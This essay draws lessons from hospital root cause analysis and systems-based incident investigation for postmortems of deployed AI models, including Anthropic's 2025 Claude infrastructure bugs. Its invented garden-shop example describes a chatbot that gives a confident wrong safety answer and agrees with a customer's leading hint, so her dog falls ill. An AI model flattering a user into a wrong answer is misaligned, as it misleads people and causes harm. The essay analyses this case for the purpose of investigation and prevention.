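# What hospital incident investigation teaches about analysing failures of deployed AI models

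## How hospitals investigate incidents and what an AI postmortem examines

Hospitals sometimes injure patients, as when a nurse sets up a pump wrongly or a surgeon implants the wrong lens. Since the 1990s, hospitals in the United States and Britain have formally investigated the worst of these events, with a team, a deadline, a written report and a list of changes to make. Companies that build AI models now write similar reports when a model misbehaves. Investigators in both fields find it hard to decide which of the many things that contributed to a failure to name as causes, and how much of the failure to attribute to each.

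### Incidents and root cause analysis

A patient safety incident is an unintended or unexpected event in care that harmed a patient or could have done so. This definition closely follows NHS England's *Serious Incident Framework* (2015), the rulebook for the English health service until the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) replaced it. It includes near misses. According to the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), American guidelines for investigators, near misses happen 10 to 300 times as often as the harmful events they foreshadow, so a hospital that studies them can find a hazard before it injures anyone. The most serious incidents are sentinel events. The Joint Commission's *Patient Safety Systems* (2025), a chapter of its accreditation manual for American hospitals, defines these as events that reach the patient and result in death, severe harm or permanent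 harm.

Hospitals have usually investigated serious incidents with root cause analysis (RCA), a family of methods for tracing an incident back to the underlying causes whose removal should prevent a repeat. Industrial accident investigators used RCA first. Healthcare borrowed it during a wider effort, beginning in the late 1990s, to learn from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power, as Peerally, Carr and colleagues recount in *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017).

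Regulation spread RCA quickly. The Joint Commission adopted a policy on sentinel events in 1996 and began requiring an RCA after each one in 1997, as Behrhorst, Gale and Van note in *The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (2025). Hospitals at first had 30 days to submit the analysis. Relias Media's *JCAHO sentinel events policy revamped again* records the extension to 45 days, the third change to the policy in a single year. Under the Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026), the limit is 45 business days (about nine weeks), and an organisation may now use another systematic method, although RCA remains the most common choice. In England, the 2015 framework gave hospitals 60 working days (about twelve weeks) and allowed six months for independent investigations.

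The National Patient Safety Foundation recommends a team of four to six people. The team excludes anyone involved in the incident but interviews them, along with the patient or family if they are willing. It draws up a timeline, compares what happened with what should have happened, and asks why each difference arose. It then writes down the causes with the evidence for each and proposes changes. One named person, never a committee, takes responsibility for each change.

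Discipline is handled separately from these investigations. NHS England told investigators that their purpose was to prevent a recurrence, and left individual accountability to employers, professional regulators and the courts. Under the American guidelines, criminal or deliberately unsafe acts likewise go to a separate process. The reason is largely practical, because staff who fear punishment stop reporting problems, and the hospital then cannot fix them.

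### Active and latent failures

*To Err is Human* (Kohn, Corrigan and Donaldson, 2000), an influential report by the US Institute of Medicine, describes a case that shows what investigators look for. A nurse was preparing three infusion pumps, machines that feed drugs into a vein at a set rate, for a heart procedure. She had joined the hospital a few weeks earlier, and one pump was a slightly different model from those she knew. The anaesthetist normally checked the pumps while she finished setting them up, but an earlier operation had delayed him that morning and he only glanced at them. Halfway through surgery, the patient's blood pressure rose. The anaesthetist started another pump, saw no drips, and opened a closed clamp on its tubing. He then left it to deal with an alarm on a different pump. When he came back, the drug was flowing freely into the patient, who had received an overdose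 but recovered.

At the review two weeks later, the anaesthetist was sure the tubing had been fitted in the pump wrongly from the start. The nurse thought the anaesthetist should have checked it. Somebody had thrown the tubing away, so nobody could settle the matter. Neither of them knew whether a pump could have a built-in mechanism to stop free flow.

Kohn and colleagues analyse the case using the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active and latent failures. An active failure happens at the front line and has an almost immediate effect. In this case, it was the free flow of the drug. Latent failures are problems in design, maintenance, management or the organisation of work, and they may go unnoticed for years. The operating room had several latent failures. Three pumps ran in parallel, and each took many steps to set up. The schedule may have left the anaesthetist too little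 time, he and the nurse did not share a standard checklist, and the hospital may not have trained its new nurse well enough on its equipment.

Each of these is a contributory factor, meaning a condition or action that made the incident more likely or worse but was not sufficient to cause it. The category is broad, and NHS England's examples included a patient's other illnesses and an out-of-date policy. Serious incidents tend to have many such factors. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer funded by the US government, cites a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. The investigators counted 17 separate errors. One was that the scheduling system listed patients by name rather than record number. Another was that a junior doctor suspected the mistake but did not challenge the cardiologists at a delicate moment.

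Kohn and colleagues point out that retraining the nurse, the obvious response to the pump case, would have left the equipment, schedule and teamwork unchanged, so the next new nurse would have faced the same conditions. They also warn of hindsight bias, in which an investigator who knows the outcome sees one element as the cause and easily overlooks the rest.

### Strong and weak actions

To find better remedies than retraining, investigators still use a ranking that the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, produced in 2001. The department adapted it from one that other industries had long applied to worker safety. Remedies rank higher the less they depend on somebody remembering to do the right thing.

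The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Essentials Toolkit* (2019) applies the ranking to a patient's fall. Nursing staff were washing the patient in a shower room when he slid off his chair and hit his face, hip and shoulder. A strong action is to require a shower chair with straps that prevent sliding. An intermediate action is to identify patients at risk of falling and send extra staff to help them shower. A weak action is to retrain the nursing staff in how to shower patients.

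Similar actions can fall into different levels. Having two nurses independently calculate a high-risk dose is an intermediate action, but having one nurse check the other's calculation is a weak one, presumably because the second nurse tends to be influenced by the first nurse's answer. Some placements are debatable. The National Patient Safety Foundation lists "tangible involvement by leadership" as a strong action, along with redesigned tubing that physically cannot fit the wrong socket, although leaders are as likely to forget things as nurses are.

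Weak actions such as training and written policies are still useful, because they tell staff what is expected of them and can fill the gap until a stronger action is ready. They become a problem when a hospital relies on them alone. The Joint Commission now requires every plan after a sentinel event to include at least one action of intermediate strength or better. However, the ranking is only a prediction based on the type of remedy, so a hospital still has to check whether a particular remedy worked.

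### Four things that "learning" can mean

Nearly everyone who writes about incidents says that the aim is to learn from them. The word covers at least four different achievements, and an investigation can manage one without the others:

- a better explanation of what happened
- a stronger recommendation, in the sense of the ranking above
- a change that the hospital carries out
- fewer repeats of the harm

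An investigation can explain an incident without preventing the next one, as a case described by Peerally and colleagues shows. In a large hospital, an experienced eye surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room, one brought by an assistant and one by the surgeon, and that the double check had failed. This was a better explanation than "the surgeon made a mistake". But the action plan called for a protocol stressing the surgeon's own responsibility to select the lens, a training programme, improved documentation, and a poster about double checks. Apart perhaps from the documentation, these are weak actions, and none of them would keep a second lens out of the room. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient, this time a lens the surgeon had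 selected.

Hospitals also fail to make many of the changes their investigations recommend. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that between 45% and 70% of recommended actions are implemented. Even when a hospital makes a change, it may have no effect. The American guidelines therefore separate process measures, which show whether staff carried out the action, from outcome measures, which show whether it worked. Suppose a hospital introduces new technology to get staff to use hand gel. A process measure would be to watch 100 encounters between staff and patients over a week, with a target of 95% compliance. An outcome measure would be a 20% fall in the infections that staff pass to patients.

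Fewer repeat incidents is the achievement patients care about, and the hardest to demonstrate. Serious incidents of any one type are rare in any one hospital, and Kohn and colleagues observe that large failures arise from a mix of factors unlikely to recur in the same combination. A year without an identical accident may therefore be very weak evidence of improvement. A study that reports "learning" after an investigation should state which of the four it measured, because a hospital can do well on the first three while its rate of harm stays the same.

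### From software reviews to the AI postmortem

AI companies took the postmortem, a written analysis of a failure, from software engineering. Communications of the ACM's *Beyond the ‘Fix-It’ Treadmill* links the growing interest in postmortems to software firms' shift from shipping boxed programs for customers to run to running the programs themselves on large banks of servers. An outage now costs these firms money immediately.

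The typical postmortem in that account is a one-hour meeting a few days after the incident. Engineers go through a timeline and then list fixes meant to keep it from happening again. Many firms want these reviews to be blameless, so that the engineers involved can describe what they did without fear of punishment. Hospitals profess a similar ethos, and it is just as hard to live up to in both settings. In some postmortems, someone is assigned to remind everyone that the meeting is blameless, but the others may not believe it.

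In an industry survey that the article reports, 91% of respondents saw collecting fixes as the core purpose of a postmortem, which corresponds to recommendations among the four achievements. The article's own case study, which followed twelve engineers at one company for three months, found a different use. The engineers used old postmortems to correct their understanding of how the whole system fitted together, including which teams needed to talk to each other. They learned in the sense of gaining a better explanation, which a list of fixes would not have given them.

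An AI postmortem is harder than a review of an ordinary outage. When a conventional program fails, engineers can often find the faulty line of code or the bad setting. A language model's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of text and feedback, so no engineer wrote a line that produced the bad answer. The model's behaviour also varies with its instructions, tools and users. The investigator therefore needs a way to identify where a cause lies.

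### Four places to look for a cause

In an invented example, a garden-supplies shop puts a chatbot on its website, using a language model from an AI company. A customer who has sprayed her lawn with weedkiller asks how long to keep her dog off it. The chatbot answers one hour, but the label on the bottle gives 24 hours. She lets the dog out, and it falls ill.

The wrong answer is the active failure. Behind it, the causes may lie in four places.

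Training is everything that shaped how the model tends to behave before the incident, including the training data, the rewards it received and any fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). For example, the people who rated the model's answers during training may have preferred confident ones, and the model may have learned to give a number when the right answer was "I don't know".

Deployment context consists of the model's tools, permissions, network access, task, and system prompt (the standing instructions the business gives the model before any customer arrives). In the system prompt, the shop told the chatbot to answer every product question itself and not to refer customers to the telephone line. The chatbot could search the shop's catalogue, which listed prices and sizes but no safety labels.

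User interaction covers what the user asked, said and did, and how the exchange developed. The chatbot's first reply was vague. The customer then wrote that the dog was desperate to go out and that an hour was surely enough, and the chatbot agreed with her. Her message can be listed as a factor without blaming her. Hospital investigators make the same distinction between contributing to an incident and being to blame for it. PSNet describes an adolescent who guessed her own weight 30 kilograms too low. Staff used her guess, and her insulin drip ran too slowly for at least a day. Her guess was a contributory factor, but the hospital was responsible for relying on it.

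Oversight is the testing, monitoring and escalation that should catch or limit a failure, together with the authority to stop the model. Before launch, the shop had tested the model on questions about deliveries and refunds but not on any about poisons. Two customers had already complained about similar answers, but their emails went to an inbox nobody read.

These are places where a cause can lie, and they do not correspond one-to-one with companies. The AI company trained the model, but it may also have tested it for this kind of error, which is oversight. The shop wrote the system prompt and neglected the inbox. An investigator who finds a cause in the deployment context still has not shown who should have prevented it.

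Asking whether the failure would have happened without a given factor can identify several causes, but it can't rank them. The shop could test some of these factors by resampling. It would remove the instruction about the telephone line, run the model many times from the customer's last message, and count how often the answer is still one hour. But suppose the answer also improves when the shop removes the customer's hint instead, or uses a differently trained model. Suppose too that somebody reading the complaints would have shut the chatbot down the week before. Then changing any one of these four things would have kept the dog well.

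## The case for finding a root cause

The investigator in the garden-shop example is left with too many causes. Root cause analysis is a practical way to shorten the list. The investigator looks for removable causes, gets someone to remove them, and checks that the change worked.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) was an early developer of root cause analysis (RCA) for hospitals. It set up a National Center for Patient Safety in 1998 and two years later replaced its existing "focused reviews" with RCA. Bagian, Gosbee and colleagues compared the two methods in *The Veterans Affairs root cause analysis system in action* (2002) and found that investigators had moved from looking for human errors to looking for weaknesses in the system. They had not yet studied whether the resulting changes made patients safer. James Bagian later co-chaired the panel that wrote RCA2 ("root cause analysis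 and action"), the 2015 American guidelines, which share most of their steps with the VA's method.

### From timeline to measure

The National Patient Safety Foundation illustrates RCA2 with an invented near miss. A man with lung disease arrives for an MRI scan, pulling his oxygen cylinder. As he approaches the scanner, its magnet pulls the steel cylinder through the air, past the technician and into the machine. The technician hits the emergency shutdown, which releases the liquid helium that cools the magnet. The cylinder injures nobody, but the scanner is out of service for five days.

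The hospital first decides whether to investigate. It scores each event on severity and probability, and for a near miss it uses the worst plausible outcome. The cylinder could have killed someone, so the event gets the top score and a full investigation.

The team then draws a timeline, here with twelve steps, and asks why each step happened. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's guide for its own investigators tells teams to continue until they run out of questions or answers, and to ask again whenever an answer blames a person. So the team can't stop at "the technician let the cylinder in." He let it in because he thought a colleague had already swapped it for one that was safe near the magnet. He thought so because the hospital's procedure was to make the swap before he met the patient, and the two kinds of cylinder looked identical. His checklist left out cylinders because supplying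 them was the hospital's job. He was also in a hurry. A doctor had called him away while he was questioning the patient, the unit was three appointments behind, and staff had learned the day before that waiting times were their new quality measure.

Next, the team writes causal statements, each of which links a cause to an effect and then to the event. Five "rules of causation", which the VA adapted from a report on aircraft maintenance, govern the wording:

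- The statement must show how the cause led to the event.
- It must describe the problem and avoid vague criticism. "The manual is poorly written" becomes "the manual had 8-point type and no illustrations, so nurses rarely used it".
- A human error must have a preceding cause.
- So must a breach of procedure.
- A failure to act counts as a cause only if somebody had a duty to act.

The rule about failures to act matters most for attribution, because in any accident there are countless things nobody did that would have prevented it. The VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Glossary of Patient Safety Terms* counts a doctor's failure to prescribe a drug as a cause only if the doctor already had a duty to prescribe it. The weedkiller's manufacturer could have telephoned every customer with a dog, but it had no duty to, so its failure to call is not a cause. The shop's failure to read its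 inbox is a cause if the shop had invited complaints there.

A factor also counts as one of the most direct causes only if the event most likely would not have happened without it, while for other causes, correcting them must make a repeat less likely. Teams ask a similar question about safeguards. *Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, a set of question lists from the VA National Center for Patient Safety, includes the question of whether the existing barriers would have prevented the event if they had worked. The technician's checklist worked as designed and the cylinder still got through, so enforcing the checklist more firmly would not have helped.

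One causal statement in the MRI example is that the entrance to the magnet room had no metal detector, which made it more likely that the cylinder would get in. The action is to install detectors at all four magnet rooms by 30 April 2015, and the hospital's engineer is responsible. The measure is a test ten days later, in which the MRI safety officer checks that five iron or steel objects, including an oxygen cylinder, set off every detector.

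This is specific, but the remedy is fairly weak. The foundation itself ranks audible alarms among the weak actions, and these detectors only sound an alarm in the control room, so somebody still has to hear it and stop the patient. Piping oxygen into the magnet room would probably be stronger, because patients could leave their cylinders outside. The measure also tests only whether the alarms work, not whether fewer cylinders enter the room.

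### A stopping point, an owner and a check

Investigators can always ask why again. Asking why the technician hurried leads to the waiting-time measure, then to the hospital's finances, and eventually to national health policy. The VA National Center for Patient Safety tells teams to stop when they run out of information or see no merit in going further. In one worked example, it also deletes suggested causes that "do not lend themselves to corrective actions".

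The center's glossary defines a root cause as the most fundamental reason for an event, while its guide defines it as any event in the chain of causes that somebody can act on to prevent a recurrence. The guide's definition is much easier to use, because a team can rarely prove which cause is the most fundamental but can often tell whether it can remove a cause. This definition also allows for several root causes. Its drawback is that a team's report may omit a cause that nobody at the hospital can fix, however much it mattered.

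RCA2 requires the person who owns an action to have the authority and resources to carry it out. It also calls for the chief executive, or another senior manager, to approve or reject each action. A manager who rejects one has to give the reason, and the team then devises a replacement. Some evidence suggests that ownership helps. *Trolling the RCA* (2017), a Patient Safety Solutions column defending the method, cites a VA study in which hospitals never carried out 30% of the actions and only partly carried out another 25%. The hospitals were more likely to complete actions assigned to specific departments or people.

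The column also describes what may be the best hospital example of a removable cause. Nurses sometimes killed patients by accidentally injecting concentrated potassium chloride, which hospitals kept in vials on the wards although nurses had little reason to use it there. Hospitals eventually removed the vials. Anyone can check that they are gone by looking in the cupboard, and the remedy works even when the ward is busy and the nurse is inexperienced. But the deaths had occurred one at a time in many hospitals, and it took years for anyone to see how widespread they were.

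### Three bugs in Claude

Hospitals can only imagine what would have happened without a given cause. Software engineers can often run the failure again and find out.

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's model Claude complained that its answers had become worse or inconsistent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), Anthropic traced the problem to three separate bugs in the systems that run the model.

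A routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Another was a configuration mistake on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the mistake caused errors in this step that corrupted the text. It affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

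The remaining bug was a latent one in a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Before writing each token, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software then picks out the most probable ones, which it can do faster with an approximate method. The bug made this method go wrong on TPUs, and Claude Haiku 3.5 gave degraded answers for almost two weeks.

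RCA suits defects like these because engineers can recreate the conditions in which they appear. An engineer can send the same requests through a suspect server and a healthy one and compare the results. If changing one setting makes the fault disappear, the engineer has run the removal test as a real experiment. The attribution is also unusually clear, because the bugs lay in the deployment context, broadly understood, and nobody needed to retrain Claude to fix them.

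The diagnosis still took a long time. Anthropic's incident notices, *Model output quality* (2025), date the earliest bug to 5 August. The company announced on 12 September, more than five weeks later, that it had identified the root causes. Claude runs on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. The complaints looked like normal variation at first, and when they became too numerous for that, they did not point to any single cause.

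Overlapping bugs also interfere with the removal test. If engineers find and fix one bug, complaints about the others keep arriving, which can make a correct diagnosis look wrong. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had fixed two bugs but was still investigating reports about Opus 4.1, a model that neither bug was known to affect. If it had stopped investigating then, its explanation would have been accurate but incomplete.

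Correcting the faulty code is a strong action because it removes the hazard. But the three bugs do not explain why Anthropic took weeks to notice them, which is a question about oversight. The company promised more sensitive evaluations, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating users' complaints without sacrificing their privacy. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted by InfoQ, was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. He thought the test for the compiler bug was more a demonstration of the fault than a check that would catch it next time.

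### The trouble with five whys

Investigators often reduce the repeated "why" to a formula, the five whys, and treat the fifth answer as the root cause. Taiichi Ohno made the formula central to Toyota's production system, and the World Health Organization, the English NHS and the Joint Commission have all promoted it in healthcare. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) argues that hospitals should stop using it to investigate incidents.

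Trainers like to teach the technique with a story about a monument in Washington. In the story, the harsh chemicals used to clean off pigeon droppings are wearing away the stone. The pigeons come to eat spiders, the spiders come to eat midges, and the midges come because the monument is the first to light up at night, so the solution is to turn the lights on an hour later. Card reports that the real monument was the Lincoln Memorial, that water did the damage, and that pigeons had nothing to do with it. The midges were real, and the later lighting reduced their number by about 85%. But tourists who had driven hundreds of miles to take photographs complained every day, and the lights went back to the earlier time.

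In Card's hospital example, a patient receives somebody else's medicine. Nobody had checked the patient's wristband, because it was missing, because the printer was broken, because a label had jammed, because the printer was badly designed. Another team could start from patients with similar names sharing a room and trace that, through a nursing shortage and an outbreak of norovirus, to a culture of "just get the job done". Both chains are reasonable, but one leads to a new printer and the other to a change in how the whole ward works. Card's tree diagram of the incident has 30 causal pathways and more than 75 causes. The five whys would find one or two of those causes, or less than 3%.

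That percentage overstates the problem, because the 75 causes are not equally worth fixing. Card points out that if staff could not give a medicine without checking the wristband, all the more distant causes would stop mattering for this kind of error, so fixing a single well-chosen cause can be enough. His better objection is that the five whys leads to the most distant cause, and there is no reason to think that is the best place to intervene. With Claude, an investigator could go past the three bugs to Anthropic's decision to use three kinds of chip. Philipp Schmid, an engineer at Google DeepMind, wondered whether that flexibility was worth the trouble. The decision may well be a deeper cause, but reversing it would be a far larger change than fixing the bugs.

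### The second wrong lens

The wrong-lens case is harder for defenders of RCA, because the hospital investigated the first error and another surgeon repeated it a year later. According to Peerally and colleagues, the assistant brought in the wrong lens for the first operation. Staff noticed soon after the operation, and the surgeon safely replaced the lens.

The investigators had found a cause that passes the removal test, since the mix-up could not have happened with only the right lens in the room, but the action plan left that cause in place. Even a rule allowing only one lens in the room might not have prevented the second error, because that lens could have been the wrong one. Removing the cause of one incident may not prevent the same injury from happening in another way.

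Peerally and colleagues think the trouble starts with the term "root cause", which suggests that there is one cause, or a few. Investigators then tend to produce a simple story in which one thing leads to the next. Timelines and the five whys encourage this because they arrange events chronologically, which makes it harder to see several conditions acting together.

Their other criticisms undermine the practical advantages of RCA. Teams working to a deadline may stop at "a cause of mutual convenience", which leaves out anything the hospital considers beyond its remit or capacities. Giving each action an owner does not help when the cause lies with a drug or equipment supplier, because the hospital has no authority over the supplier. The garden shop would have the same difficulty with a model trained by another company. Checking that an action worked may miss new risks it created. A hospital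 that studies incidents one at a time may also spend heavily on preventing a very rare event while leaving the conditions behind it in place.

*Root Cause Analysis Gone Wrong* (Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) describes a kidney transplant in which the anaesthetist gave the patient 30,000 units of heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, when the surgeon had asked for 3,000. The patient bled heavily and lost his new kidney. The surgeon, who was influential at the hospital, complained to its leaders about incompetence. The investigation dealt only with the anaesthetist's error. The hospital dismissed him and changed nothing that would stop someone else from making the same error.

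### The defenders' reply

Defenders accept much of this criticism but attribute the failures to poor practice. The National Patient Safety Foundation calls the term "root cause analysis" problematic because it implies a single cause, and kept it only because it was familiar. It tells teams to look for several contributing factors and makes the five whys optional. Its warning signs of a failing review include naming an individual as the cause and proposing no action of at least intermediate strength. The heparin investigation barely qualifies as a root cause analysis by these standards.

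Patient Safety Solutions blames weak actions, which are common in hospital investigations, along with poor follow-up and a failure to share lessons. The wrong-lens problem had led to one of the first surgical "timeouts", a pause for checks before an operation, more than twenty years earlier. Many hospitals had similar cases, but few heard about the others' cases or solutions. Jessica Behrhorst, who teaches RCA2, recalls in Behrhorst, Gale and Van's *In Conversation with Jessica Behrhorst about The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (2025) that hospitals using the older method made staff explain their "bad decision" to a large meeting that included the hospital's leaders. Some staff called in sick to avoid it. The finished report then sat in a binder until something similar happened.

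This reply works well for the heparin case but less well for the lens case. RCA2 requires at least one action of intermediate strength, and the foundation ranks "enhanced documentation" as intermediate. The lens hospital's plan included improved documentation, so it might have met the requirement. Behrhorst also says that RCA2 uses the five whys to build causal chains, so hospitals adopting the reformed method may still learn the technique Card wants them to abandon. She encourages hospitals to adopt whichever parts of RCA2 they are ready for, which is sensible advice for a busy hospital but makes the method hard to test, because a defender can always blame a failure on the missing parts.

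A 2013 study cited by PSNet provides some evidence for the method. VA facilities that performed fewer than four RCAs had higher rates of adverse events than those that performed more. But well-run hospitals probably investigate more and also injure fewer patients, so the study does not show that the investigations caused the lower rates.

Asking for several causes can also miss how they interact, because each causal statement links one cause to the event. In the MRI example, the identical cylinders were more dangerous because the technician was in a hurry, and his hurry was more dangerous because the checklist left out cylinders. A team could write a correct statement about each of these three causes and still leave out these interactions.

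## The case for analysing the whole system

Supporters of systems-based investigation think that investigators usually need to explain how causes combined, as they did in the MRI example. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2025) describes safety as an "emergent property" of healthcare, which arises from how people, tasks, tools, organisation and environment interact. An investigator who looks at only one of these will therefore not understand the incident.

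In the garden-shop chatbot case, an investigator can't meaningfully assign one share of the dog's illness to the instruction never to mention the telephone line and another to the catalogue's lack of safety labels, because the harm depended on the two together. The instruction did no harm when customers asked about deliveries, and the missing labels would have done none if the chatbot had passed questions about poisons to a person.

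### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) summarises an incident at a radiotherapy clinic. Therapists were positioning a woman with breast cancer for her second session, using a system that compares the surface of the patient's body with a stored reference. By default, the system had loaded the reference for a different part of her treatment. Partway through the session, a therapist noticed that she was lying slightly out of position, but the difference was below the threshold for action. The therapists suspected the board supporting her, checked it, found it correct and carried on. One of them saw that the wrong reference was open only after the session had ended.

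Nothing broke in this case. The system measured her position against the reference it had loaded, and the therapists followed their threshold. The engineer Nancy Leveson built a theory of accidents around cases like this. She argues that not every failed part causes an accident, and that accidents can happen when no part has failed.

Causes can also run in both directions. In an example from Wong and Pawlicki, managers write a flawed procedure, which leads staff to do something unsafe. But the procedure stays flawed partly because staff do not report such events to the managers. An investigator who keeps asking why has to stop somewhere, and in this loop could stop at either group.

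Jens Rasmussen, another safety theorist, described how systems get worse. People try to save effort and organisations try to save money. Each saving makes sense to the person who makes it, but together the savings weaken the safeguards. Backup checks can hide this, because when a second check catches an error, often nobody notices that the first has stopped working.

### Work as imagined and work as done

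Investigators often compare what staff did with what the policy required, but NHS England warns that the policy may be a poor guide to normal work. It distinguishes between work as procedures prescribe it, as managers imagine it, as staff describe it, and as staff actually do it. Investigators can learn about the last of these only by watching staff work.

HSSIB, England's national patient safety investigator, did so after a wrong-lens operation at another hospital. Its report *Insertion of an incorrect intraocular lens* describes an 86-year-old woman's cataract operation. Three eye surgeons needed the same examination room that morning. Her surgeon, a temporary consultant, waited half an hour for it and had no computer there on which to choose her lens. The computer in the operating room had no mouse, so someone had to borrow one. By then he was late, and he chose a lens using the figures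 for her right eye, although he was about to operate on the left. The software would not save his choice and displayed no reason. He tried four times, assumed there was a technical fault, and typed the lens in by hand. A nurse twice questioned a mismatch in the figures, but she felt she knew too little about lens selection to press the point. The patient could see well enough afterwards that she did not need another operation on that eye.

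The hospital's safeguards were weaker in practice than on paper. Staff said they routinely used the surgical safety checklist, and the hospital's audits supported this. But when HSSIB's investigators watched an operating room there, some of the team took no part in the checks, and staff filled in the form afterwards. National guidance also required at least two people, including the surgeon, to check the formulas and calculations behind each lens. Four surgeons told HSSIB that this was not feasible because operating-room staff were not trained in those calculations.

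If an investigator finds that staff broke such a rule, the breach cannot by itself explain why this operation went wrong, because staff presumably break the rule in most operations, including the successful ones. The usual practice may still be unsafe, and staff who are used to a workaround may no longer see it as a hazard. For example, a surgeon who had helped to buy the software struggled to list its faults, because "we just get used to working around it".

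### SEIPS, AcciMap and CAST

Looking at "the whole system" is not a method until somebody says what to look at. SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, supplies a list. NHS England's *SEIPS quick reference guide and work system explorer* (2022) divides a place of work into six groups of factors:

- people, including patients
- tasks
- tools and technology
- organisation, such as staffing and schedules
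- internal environment, such as space, noise and layout
- external environment, such as regulation and national policy

The investigator looks for factors in every group and then asks how those factors affected one another. Beginners tend to leave out the second step. Trainers quoted in HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)* describe staff who sort factors into separate "buckets" and stop there, which produces a tidier list of causes but doesn't show how they interacted.

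AcciMap, which puts Rasmussen's ideas into practice, arranges factors by who controls them. *Taking a mixed-methods approach to collision investigation* lists the usual six levels from bottom to top: equipment and surroundings, the actions of the people involved, company management, local government, regulators and professional associations, and national government. The investigator identifies who had safety responsibilities at each level, places each factor beside the person or body concerned, and draws arrows from causes to effects. Decisions should travel down these levels and information about daily work should travel up. *Designing System Reforms* calls this "vertical integration" and links its absence to accidents.

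Leveson's method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), treats safety as a problem of control. To control something, a person or organisation needs a suitable goal, the power to act, an accurate picture of the situation, and feedback showing what is happening. The investigator draws a diagram of who controls whom, with instructions running down and feedback running up, then asks what each controller did, what they believed, and why that belief made sense at the time.

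In Wong and Pawlicki's account of the radiotherapy incident, the therapists thought the shift in position was acceptable because the positioning system showed the patient within tolerance and would otherwise have switched off the beam. The treatment planner, who worked mainly at another site, had aimed the two parts of the treatment at different central points, and thought the two sites' procedures differed because of billing. The department's manager had limited X-ray checks to spare patients radiation, and had not given the therapists a robust procedure for investigating a discrepancy. The manufacturers had sold devices that only partly worked together. The analysts also looked for problems affecting several controllers at once, and found that similar incidents had happened at the organisation's other centres without much discussion.

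CAST analysts avoid the phrase "failed to" because it tends to end the inquiry. In the garden shop, "the owner failed to stop the chatbot" is true but not very informative. The owner could have switched it off but lacked feedback, because the complaints were in an inbox that nobody read. Adding another line to the system prompt would not fix that lack of feedback.

The London Protocol, first published in 2004, is closer to RCA. Its users draw up a timeline, identify problems in the care, and check each against a list of contributory factors that ranges from the patient's condition to the institution's finances. *Systems analysis of clinical incidents*, by Vincent, Irving and colleagues, describes the development of a new, expanded edition.

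### The wrong lens again

Applying SEIPS to the earlier wrong-lens case shows how little anyone outside the hospital knows about it. The table sorts the summary published by Peerally and colleagues into the six groups and adds questions an investigator would have to ask.

| Group | What the summary supports | What an investigator would have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| People | An assistant and an experienced surgeon each brought a lens | Did each know the other was fetching one? |
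| Tasks | The double check failed | What did staff compare the lens with? |
| Tools and technology | Nothing | Did both people use the same record, and was it easy to misread? |
| Internal environment | Two lenses were in the room | Where were they, and how alike did the boxes look? |
| Organisation | After the error, the hospital planned a protocol, training, better documentation and a poster | Who was supposed to fetch the lens before that? Was the surgeon running late? |
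| External environment | Nothing | Did suppliers, national guidance or waiting-time targets play a part? |

The empty cells do not show that the hospital's software was good or that targets put no pressure on its staff. The summary is only a few paragraphs long, and the investigators may have looked into both the software and the targets, but their action plan addresses neither.

The most useful question is probably why two people each brought a lens. HSSIB's case suggests one possible answer. At one of the hospital trust's two sites, anybody on the team could fetch the lens, while at the other the surgeon did it. The surgeon had mostly worked at the first site, so he expected a colleague to bring the lens, and the team began its final check without one. The opposite misunderstanding would put two lenses in the room, with everyone following the procedure they knew. Nobody has shown that this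 happened in the earlier case, but an investigator could find out in an afternoon by asking the assistant and the surgeon whose job it normally was to fetch the lens.

On an AcciMap, the two lenses go at the bottom and the actions of the assistant, the surgeon and the checkers go one level up. The summary supports all of these entries, but the higher levels consist almost entirely of questions. Had managers given two people the same job? Did the bodies that paid for the surgery press the hospital to treat more patients? Had a regulator ever tested the lens software for ease of use? Had the government set a standard for matching implants to patients?

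The summary does support a management-level factor in the second operation, the mostly weak action plan from the first investigation. An AcciMap of the second error should therefore include that investigation and the question of whether anyone had carried out its plan.

These questions lead to different remedies. If two procedures were in use, the hospital could keep only one. If staff were choosing lenses in a rush, surgeons could choose them earlier. Seven consultants questioned by HSSIB agreed that they would make fewer errors if they had time to review each patient's records a week before surgery. If staff were misreading the boxes, the hospital could scan a barcode on each box and have a computer compare it with the lens on record. A second human check would be less useful, since both checkers may be rushed and miss the same thing.

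HSSIB found that 44% of 74 wrong-lens incidents reported nationally over 34 months occurred because somebody brought the wrong lens into the operating room and the final check missed it. Another 24% occurred because somebody selected the wrong lens in the first place. A scanner could catch the wrong box, but it would approve a wrong selection, because the box would match the record. The summary of the earlier case leaves out whether the second surgeon picked up the wrong box or selected the wrong lens from the records, so it is unclear whether a scanner would have prevented the repeat.

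The software in HSSIB's case needed a different fix. It could have warned the surgeon that he was using the figures for the wrong eye. Blocking manual entry would have been simpler, but surgeons need to enter figures manually for some patients, such as those who have had laser surgery. The manufacturer was also wary of adding too many warnings, because users learn to ignore them.

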